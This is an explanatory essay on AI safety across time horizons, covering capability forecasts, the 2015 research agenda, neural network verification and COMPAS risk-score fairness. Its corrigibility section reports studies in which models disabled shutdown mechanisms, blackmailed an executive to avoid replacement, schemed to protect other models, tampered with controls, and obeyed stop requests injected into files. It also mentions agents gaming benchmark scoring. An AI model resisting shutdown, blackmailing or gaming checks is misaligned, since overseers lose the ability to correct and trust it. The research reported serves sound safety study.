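# Short-, medium- and long-term challenges of building advanced AI, and how safety research addresses each

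## What short, medium and long term mean in AI safety

AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People who work on it commonly sort its problems by how far off they are. Short-term, or near-term, problems are already here or imminent, such as software that scores one group of people unfairly or a self-driving car that crashes. Medium-term problems are roughly five to fifteen years away. Long-term problems come with AI systems much more capable than today's, and they include existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Besides timing, the labels reflect judgements about how capable AI must become before the harm can occur, how sure anyone can be of it, and how bad it would be. They go out of date when expectations about AI progress change.

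### Basic terms

Most of today's AI systems are trained models. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training changes those values step by step until the model's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a good score. Developers choose the data and how outputs are scored, but they do not write the resulting behaviour by hand, so it can surprise them. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions or write computer code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

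An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human input at each step. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches humans on most cognitive tasks, although definitions vary. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* defines AGI as systems that outperform humans on most tasks.

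Two research communities study the harms of AI. AI ethics deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and social effects, mostly of systems already in use. AI safety, broadly defined, covers all harm from AI, but many people use the term only for accidents, loss of control and catastrophe. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a small circle of nonprofits focused mainly on existential risks has nearly monopolised the term.

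### Four dimensions behind two words

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) reviews definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" AI issues and finds that a single definition can mix different criteria. For example, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Definitions like these have no obvious place for a problem that today's AI causes but whose worst effects come decades later.

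Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore split the two words into four dimensions:

- *Capabilities*: whether research deals with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones.
- *Impacts*: whether it deals with immediate effects on society or with effects much further into the future.
- *Certainty*: whether it deals with effects that are fairly certain and well understood or with more speculative ones.
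- *Extremity*: whether it deals with effects at all scales or gives priority to those that may be especially large.

All four are matters of degree. The first two concern time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone use them as the axes of a grid. Four issues illustrate the grid.

| | Current AI systems | Much more advanced AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effects | A self-driving car causes an accident | An autonomous weapon that can tell soldiers from civilians chooses targets in a war |
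| Lasting effects | Automated decisions entrench inequality between groups | A system more intelligent than humans escapes human control |

The old labels work for the standard examples of the near and the long term, the car accident and the escaped superhuman system. They fail for the lower left-hand cell. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that present algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and whether data-hungry applications are already changing what people expect of privacy. The effects of an ordinary loan-scoring system, for example, can outlast it by decades. If it wrongly turns down applicants from one district, those families build up less wealth, their children start with less, and the records of the next generation then seem to confirm the score.

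Autonomous weapons, which select and fire on targets by themselves, are a useful example for the upper right-hand cell. The debate about them is largely about whether they can distinguish combatants from civilians. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) judged that the AI of 2020 could not do so adequately, but that later AI might. A weapon that could would require a real advance in capability, yet it would affect people on the first day it was used. "Immediate" therefore has to mean soon after deployment here. If it meant soon from today, the weapon would belong in the cell only if the advance were near, and placing it there would require a forecast.

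The other two dimensions, certainty and extremity, have less to do with time than with why researchers choose particular problems. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which he thought nobody could work on productively because nobody has set foot there. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, preferred, other things equal, to work on developments that would affect more people more deeply. Favoring more certain problems conflicts with favoring larger ones because the largest possible harms are mostly the least certain. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict causes much of the division between the communities. Moral views also affect the choice, since a researcher who gives priority to the worst off may work on AI and social justice regardless of whether or when she expects superhuman machines to arrive.

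Confusing the dimensions has led people to argue past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, which is a claim about severity. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered him with a claim about timing, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed an early date. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the dispute as a disagreement about whether work on the problem today is important and has a chance of success.

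### The medium term

Research clustered on the short and long term, so the middle received little attention. Prunkl and Whittlestone say they are among the few who work near it. They study the medium- to long-term effects of AI systems not far beyond present ones, and they chose that area mainly because others had neglected it.

Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, lists six ways to draw the boundaries: by calendar year, by how feasible the AI is, by how certain it is that someone can build it, by its capability, by the size of its impacts and by urgency. He deliberately combines two of them in his own definitions, because people in the debate do the same. Near-term AI already exists or is under development with a clear path to deployment and no need for a major breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. The medium term is the period between, and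 Baum hopes it might interest both people who focus on near-term AI and people who focus on long-term AI. Edward Parson and colleagues had earlier defined the medium term by governance, as the period when AI is used more widely and with greater consequences than in the near term, but humans still largely control how it is developed and deployed.

Neither definition contains a date. Baum gives the example of the B-52H bomber, which dates from the 1960s and which the US Air Force plans to fly through the 2050s. Current AI installed in one would remain near-term AI by his definition even if it were still running three decades later. Conversely, human-level AI would count as long-term AI even if someone built it next year.

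Other authors define the terms in years. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe medium-term effects as those that current trends might have on whole sectors in 5 to 10 years. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* proposes 5 to 15 years. It also gives the best reason for studying this period, the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to predict before it is well developed, but by the time they are clear, it is often too late to change them.

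Both halves of the dilemma apply to AI. Work on present harms tends to be reactive. Racial bias in software that rates prisoners for parole, for example, was widely accepted as a problem only after highly publicised mistakes, and such harms get harder to repair as AI systems move into more important parts of society. Work on human-level AI rests on such broad assumptions that it gives little guidance for decisions today. The Cambridge essay suggests that there is a "sweet spot" between the two, where effects are close enough to present trends to prepare for but distant enough not to be entrenched yet. Its candidates include language models that run fake online personas and machine learning inside critical infrastructure, where an accident could kill many people.

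The argument is sound, but it depends on how fast the technology develops. If human-level AI arrived in 2028, Baum's medium term would end that year, and a window of 5 to 15 years counted from 2026 would fall entirely in his long term. The period in which effects are foreseeable would then hardly overlap with the period in which they can still be changed, so there would be no sweet spot left. Baum warned that the categories shift as time passes. Prunkl and Whittlestone's medium term of 5 to 10 years, counted from 2020, runs from 2025 to 2030, so we are now in it.

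### Measuring how fast capabilities grow

Placing a problem on a horizon requires a forecast of when the AI that causes it will exist. The measure forecasters have used most in recent years is the task time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR introduced it in March 2025 and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The name can be confusing, because a task time horizon is a length of task, not a direct measure of how far off a problem is.

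METR starts from more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can mark automatically. It pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent built on the model under test then attempts each task six times. Staff check for runs in which the agent tricked the marking, and correct the scores. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success for each task length. One can write such a curve as

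P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon. When t equals H the fraction is one half, so H is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. METR also reports the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time, which is always shorter. With β equal to 1, for instance, it would be a quarter of H.

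A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. On tasks it completes, the agent is typically several times faster. Its success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, so it does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for somebody with little background on the task, like a new hire, who usually needs longer than a colleague who knows the project. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge an agent's output as a whole instead of having a program score it.

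In 2026 models began to exceed the range that METR's test could measure reliably. In March Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster on METR's staff, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her January forecast already felt much too conservative. She had predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, up from about five for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That model's successor, released two and a half months after it, already had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the test's tasks are that long, and for many of the long ones the human completion times are estimated rather than measured. The same month METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% and those for older ones by less. Since May METR has marked all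 measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks.

METR published new evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training may explain part of the gap, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and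 mathematics. The largest open question behind the forecasts is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other intellectual work.

### Forecasts and their milestones

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, show how quickly expectations have moved. The group's first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the time in which horizons double from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had kept to the faster trend in METR's data. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three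 years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement that the data could not have settled, and on a steady four-month doubling it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August the group had lost some confidence in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen. The group turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. Because a factor of 1 means no help, they extrapolate the factor minus 1, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling. The resulting dates were only slightly earlier than before.

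The next revision was much larger. On 5 November METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was running at roughly twice its earlier rate, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development down. This is a higher bar than the Automated Coder, because it requires AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. The November forecasts put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

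These dates are uncertain. The group's several methods give answers for the Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028, but the methods share inputs, and METR's report was the largest single influence on the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of this size by November. Something in the model was wrong, and Lifland and his co-authors say they reached no strong conclusion about what.

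Others read the same evidence more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Ramez Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released on AI use inside the companies, where work is messier than in a benchmark. He argues that the length of real task AI could manage at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His evidence bears directly on the weakest point of the time-horizon method. But it includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail. The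 November forecasts rest on Anthropic, so to some extent the two sides are describing different companies.

Forecasts of human-level AI have long varied even more. In 2020, Baum compared several surveys of AI researchers and found estimates spread over many decades, some of them quite soon. He doubted that anyone is an expert on the question. These surveys predate the current models and provide little evidence about 2027, but they show why the same danger looked remote to one researcher and close to another. Mother Jones observes that people who fear AI takeover used to place the most extreme scenario perhaps a decade away and now place it a few years away. Many of the premises behind that scenario remain hotly contested.

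Some of the remaining disagreement comes from conflating different milestones. Someone can consistently expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and AGI in the 2040s, since a system may write excellent software and still lack the judgement to choose a research direction or run an office. The relevant date for each problem is when the capability that causes it arrives. Checking code that no human has written becomes urgent by the time the Automated Coder arrives, whereas replacing nearly all office workers would require something much closer to AGI.

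## The 2015 research agenda that listed the same problems at two horizons

In early January 2015, AI researchers met economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference on the future of AI. The programme, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), covered topics from the labour market and liability for self-driving cars to when people might create human-level AI. One session was on whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was science or fiction. The research agenda that came out of the conference, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), listed short-term and long-term priorities separately, with the same four technical problems in both lists.

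### Who wrote it and who signed

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. János Kramár and Richard Mallah contributed much of the first draft. Those who commented on it included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Ryan Calo and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

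The Future of Life Institute announced a short open letter accompanying the agenda on 11 January (Galef 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). Nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter by the time *AI Magazine* printed it that winter, and the count later passed 8,000. The signatories listed in the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* include the three founders of DeepMind, the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the president of the main American association for AI, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Nick Bostrom and Oren Etzioni also signed, a year before their public disagreement about superhuman AI. Both could sign because signatories only had to agree that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely, and that there was concrete work to do; they didn't have to take a position on how likely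 any particular danger was.

Both documents describe the research as "by necessity interdisciplinary" because it involves both society and AI. For example, an engineer can estimate how often a self-driving car will misjudge a gap in traffic, but her training does not cover how the car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. An ethicist with a view on that trade-off still needs to know how reliable the sensors are and whether the car can apply his rule in time. Russell and colleagues therefore expected that simplified rules for such situations would need both kinds of expertise.

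The agenda's examples of interdisciplinary research come mostly from its short-term list, which has sections on economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The long-term list keeps only the computer science, with some decision theory and a little on how machines might acquire human values. So the agenda supports its claim that the research must be interdisciplinary much better for present problems than for distant ones.

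### Four problems, each at two horizons

Russell and colleagues define their four problems by the ways in which an AI system can fail to perform as people want.

- *Verification*: how to prove that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- *Validity*: how to make sure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences. ("Did I build the right system?")
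- *Security*: how to prevent deliberate manipulation by people without authority over the system.
- *Control*: how to keep meaningful human control once the system is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

| | Short-term list | Long-term list |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proofs about self-driving cars and other systems that learn and that operate in partly unknown surroundings | Proofs about systems that modify or improve themselves, possibly many times over |
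| Validity | Mistakes in the formal requirements; what counts as good behaviour in each application | How learned concepts carry over to radically new situations; how a system can learn human values; systems that manipulate their own reward |
| Security | Software flaws, intruders, cyberattacks that use AI | Containers for AI systems that might themselves do harm |
| Control | Handover between automatic driving and a human driver | Systems that do not resist shutdown or correction, and do not gather resources without limit |

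The short- and long-term lists are divided by capability rather than by date. The long-term list is for systems that learn with humanlike breadth and surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues did not forecast when such systems would exist. They argued that a non-negligible probability of building them was enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. They also pointed out that confident denials have a poor record. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

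### How a proof can hold while the system does harm

A verification theorem about an AI system has the form

If the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ.

Here φ stands for assumptions about the world and ψ for requirements on the system's behavior. The system can still do harm even if such a theorem is correct.

One possibility is that the assumption φ is false where the system operates. Suppose an engineer proves that a car braking from 20 metres per second stops within 30 metres if the friction coefficient μ between tyres and road is at least 0.7. The braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed and g is gravitational acceleration, so the car stops within about 29 metres when μ is 0.7. On ice, where μ is 0.1, it needs about 204 metres. The theorem is still true, since it covers only roads with enough grip, but the car may crash.

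The system may also satisfy ψ when ψ is the wrong requirement. In an example that Russell and colleagues take from Russell's textbook, someone tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its container onto the floor. It will then repeatedly dump the dirt and collect it again. If the room holds 100 grams of dirt, the robot collects a kilogram in ten rounds. An engineer could correctly prove that it collects at least 500 grams a day, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. Researchers now call this kind of failure reward hacking.

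The two failures can also combine. For example, a car may be required to keep to its lane on the assumption that the lane is clear. If a lorry has overturned in that lane, keeping to it causes a crash.

Better mathematics helps only partly. An engineer can check some assumptions in φ with measurements, but nobody can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition. Programmers already knew a milder version of this problem, since writing a correct specification is often harder than writing correct code. This limits what verification can offer at either horizon, and it is why the agenda treats validity as a separate problem.

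### Problems on one list only

Four subjects appear only in the short-term list. Labour economics covers which jobs AI will automate and in what order. Liability covers who pays when an autonomous machine causes harm. Russell and colleagues remark that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, carmakers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They also ask how the right to privacy should apply when AI can interpret surveillance footage, phone calls and emails. On autonomous weapons, they ask whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough for a ban, who is responsible when such a weapon kills the wrong person, and whether these weapons could start wars by accident.

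The agenda gives no reason for limiting these subjects to the short term, and a good one is hard to find. Effects on employment should grow as AI becomes more capable, and, as Baum noted, autonomous weapons could change too. The agenda seems to divide its subjects more by academic discipline than by time.

Three subjects appear only in the long-term list. One is the verification of systems that modify themselves, for which the agenda identifies an obstacle in mathematical logic. Such a system might act only on what it can prove from a set of rules T, and have to decide whether to replace itself with an improved version that also relies on T. To approve the replacement, it would have to prove that whatever the new version proves is true, which would amount to proving, within T, that T never leads to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of rules strong enough for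 arithmetic can prove this about itself. In 2015 it was unclear whether the problem could be avoided.

The second is containment. If validity and control remained unsolved, it might be useful to run an AI system in a container that prevents it from doing damage, perhaps designing the system and container together. A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, covers software, hardware and psychological containment, as well as tripwires and methods for detecting an intent to deceive.

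The third is corrigibility, which means that a system does not resist people who want to shut it down or correct it. Research on verification and corrigibility has since developed in very different ways.

### What can be proved about AI systems in 2026

Russell and colleagues could already point to seL4, an impressive example of verified software. Its makers had mathematically checked this kernel, the core of an operating system, against a formal specification. But people wrote seL4 line by line, while neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI, are trained. In 2015 there was only a little work on proving things about them.

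The subject now has an annual competition. Eleven teams entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns ten points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

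A typical property is local robustness. Take a network f that recognises handwritten digits, and an image x that it correctly reads as a 7. The property says that small changes to the image never alter the answer:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.

This has the same form as the 2015 theorem. The assumption φ is that the input lies within ε of x, and the requirement ψ is that the network still classifies it as a 7. Testing cannot establish this, because a standard digit image has 784 pixels, and shifting each one up or down by ε already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ variants. Verification tools instead calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each value in the network. If the lowest possible score for "7" is above the highest possible score for every other digit, the property holds. These ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the calculation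 is often inconclusive. The tool then splits the problem into smaller cases, where the ranges are tighter, and tries again until it has an answer or runs out of time. The winning entry, α,β-CROWN, combines these two methods and runs them on graphics processors.

Such proofs are guarantees, but narrow ones. A proof about one image covers only that image and others very close to it. Even for those images, many of the algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary can depend on which software runs the network. Ladner and colleagues tightened their rules for checking counterexamples this year for that reason, but concede that the problem remains. They still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

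The larger limit is that some requirements are hard to express formally. The competition's properties constrain the numbers that go into a network and come out of it, and there is no obvious way to translate "Do not deceive the user" or "stop when the operator tells you to" into such constraints. The networks are also fixed, whereas the long-term list included proofs about systems that rewrite themselves. Nobody can yet prove that an AI agent will accept being switched off, so researchers test this with experiments.

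### Corrigibility and the shutdown tests

Nate Soares and colleagues first defined corrigibility in 2015. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four parts of that definition. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes.

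Simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect a system to resist being switched off. Let V be the value its goal assigns to finishing its task, and q the chance that somebody switches it off first. The expected value is then (1 − q)V. If interfering with the switch lowers that chance to f, the expected value rises to (1 − f)V. This holds whatever the task is, so a system that cared only about its task would interfere, even without any fear of death. Thorstad objects that a system can have several goals, including respect for what people want. If defying its operators subtracts c from the expected value, interfering is better only when (q − f)V is greater than c. The conclusion then depends on which goals a system has and how it weighs them, and the general argument doesn't cover either.

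In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models interfered with being shut down. The published version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The researchers gave each model a series of simple mathematics problems and announced partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. One did so in 97% of trials in which it was explicitly told not to interfere. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. According to Thorstad, an instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4.

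Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, offered a less alarming explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same test and found that the model often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle to solve. When they stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini and two OpenAI models stopped interfering. They concluded that the models had been pursuing the user's task under unclear instructions. They did not rule out self-preservation, but thought this test could not provide good evidence of it.

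In the discussion under the post, a critic replied that this had been the original worry all along, and that it required no survival instinct, only a task that would be harder to finish if the system were switched off. A coauthor answered that the source of the goal matters. If a model resists only to finish a task somebody has just given it, an instruction can forbid the resistance, but a goal fixed in training might override any such instruction. The critic doubted that developers could anticipate every harmful shortcut and prohibit each one in writing. Clear instructions do explain most of the difference between conditions in this experiment, but it could not show whether they will still be enough for more capable systems.

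Other experiments fit the explanation less well. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which leading models, facing replacement in a simulated company, blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on work at two Californian universities in which seven models interfered with the shutdown of *other* models. Google DeepMind had found in March that scheming for self-preservation fell almost to zero when researchers removed language stressing the importance of the goal. The Californian team said its prompts contained no such language, and it did not know what caused the behaviour. It considered several explanations, including role-play and imitation of stories in the training data.

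Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks this is weak evidence about catastrophe. He notes that the mathematics test involved no serious harm, that it was one study of one task, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer. Later studies have partly addressed the second objection by using many ordinary tasks, and they found much lower rates. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic office and computing jobs in which a forbidden shortcut, such as tampering with shutdown controls or taking another team's budget, would help. The models took a shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases. Blocking the legitimate route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models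 that success was critical had no comparable effect.

The largest of these studies, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), directly addresses the objection about ambiguity. It inserted a stop request into recordings of agents at work and let each model check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 evaluations of seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two sets of benchmark tasks and in 1.4% on recorded sessions with real software developers. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about its source cannot explain those failures. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish the task first. Others agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake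 than resistance. Grok 4.6, a successor to the model that had worried Thorstad most, complied almost every time, though the tests are too different to compare directly.

Complying with every request to stop would not be safe either. Biyani and colleagues also tested unsigned requests, and on one benchmark Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of them, though it had complied with every signed one. They then hid false stop requests in files that the agents read, as an attacker might. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had ignored only 4% of the genuine unsigned requests on that benchmark, obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones. Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none of the false requests, but it had ignored nearly half of the genuine ones.

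## Risk scores in criminal courts: a harm already here

Courts across the United States use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined one of the most popular products, COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe. ProPublica's reporters found unfair risk scores by requesting public records, whereas researchers mostly have to stage an experiment to see an AI system resist its operators. In the dispute that followed, both sides had sound figures but used different standards of fairness.

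### What ProPublica measured and what Northpointe replied

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A defendant's file contains 137 items from a questionnaire and criminal records, although according to Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances* most do not affect the risk score. The company keeps the exact calculation secret.

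ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the test. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial, since the county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release at that stage. They then searched public records for new offences over the next two years. They counted a medium or high score as a flag. The results below are for the two largest groups among the 7,214 people with a full two years of records.

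| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a flag (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders without a flag (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the last two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Criminal history explains part of the gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

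Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the conclusion of racial bias. The company bases its defence on the second row of the table. About six in ten flagged people reoffended whatever their race, so a judge can interpret a flag the same way for every defendant. Statisticians call this predictive parity. ProPublica's standard, equal false positive and false negative rates, is called error rate balance.

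The percentages are open to some doubt. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important mistake in the two-year data that ProPublica compiled and many researchers reused. The conflict between the two standards would remain even with perfect data, because it follows from arithmetic.

### Why both sides could be right

Take a group of N people, of whom a share p will reoffend. The score misses a share FNR of the reoffenders, so it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people. Let PPV be the share of flagged people who reoffend. For every correct flag there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the number of mistaken flags by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity for the false positive rate:

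FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a risk score has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, meaning that 70% of the people it flags will reoffend and it misses 30% of those who will. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The score correctly flags 350 of them and wrongly flags 150 of the other 500, or 30%. In the second group, 300 people will reoffend. The score correctly flags 210 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700, or about 13%. People who will not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second.

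The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the score never flags anyone by mistake. Otherwise, a designer can only choose which measures differ between the groups. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 13% at the same PPV would mean missing 70% of its reoffenders instead of 30%. Chouldechova calculated a similar increase for the real data, where the share of Black reoffenders that COMPAS misses would have to rise from 28% to around 70%.

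The alternative is to let PPV differ, for example by setting a higher cut-off for one group. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in some cases. But a court could then treat two defendants with the same score differently because of their race, which many people would consider the plainest form of discrimination.

The right choice depends partly on what a flag leads to. If a flag added twelve months to a sentence, then at Broward County's error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about two and a half months more than their white counterparts. If a flag instead brought help, such as support in finding work, the people the score missed would have the stronger complaint. Statistics can show how much harm each option does and to whom, but which harm is acceptable is a question for law and ethics.

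Abandoning the software would not solve the problem, because the identity holds for any yes-or-no prediction, including a judge's. A judge's error rates are also harder to see. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical instruments tend to be more accurate than professional judgement.

### How police records can reinforce themselves

The base rates in the table count only people charged with new offences, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate of reoffending will be higher even if both groups behave the same way.

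Predictive policing, in which police use software and past records to decide where to send patrols, can widen such a difference. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. Each day a patrol goes to the district with more records and adds one incident. After 100 days the totals are 160 and 40, so the first district's share has risen from 60% to 80%. Every new record is accurate, but the patrol never visited the second district, so it could not find out that crime there was just as common.

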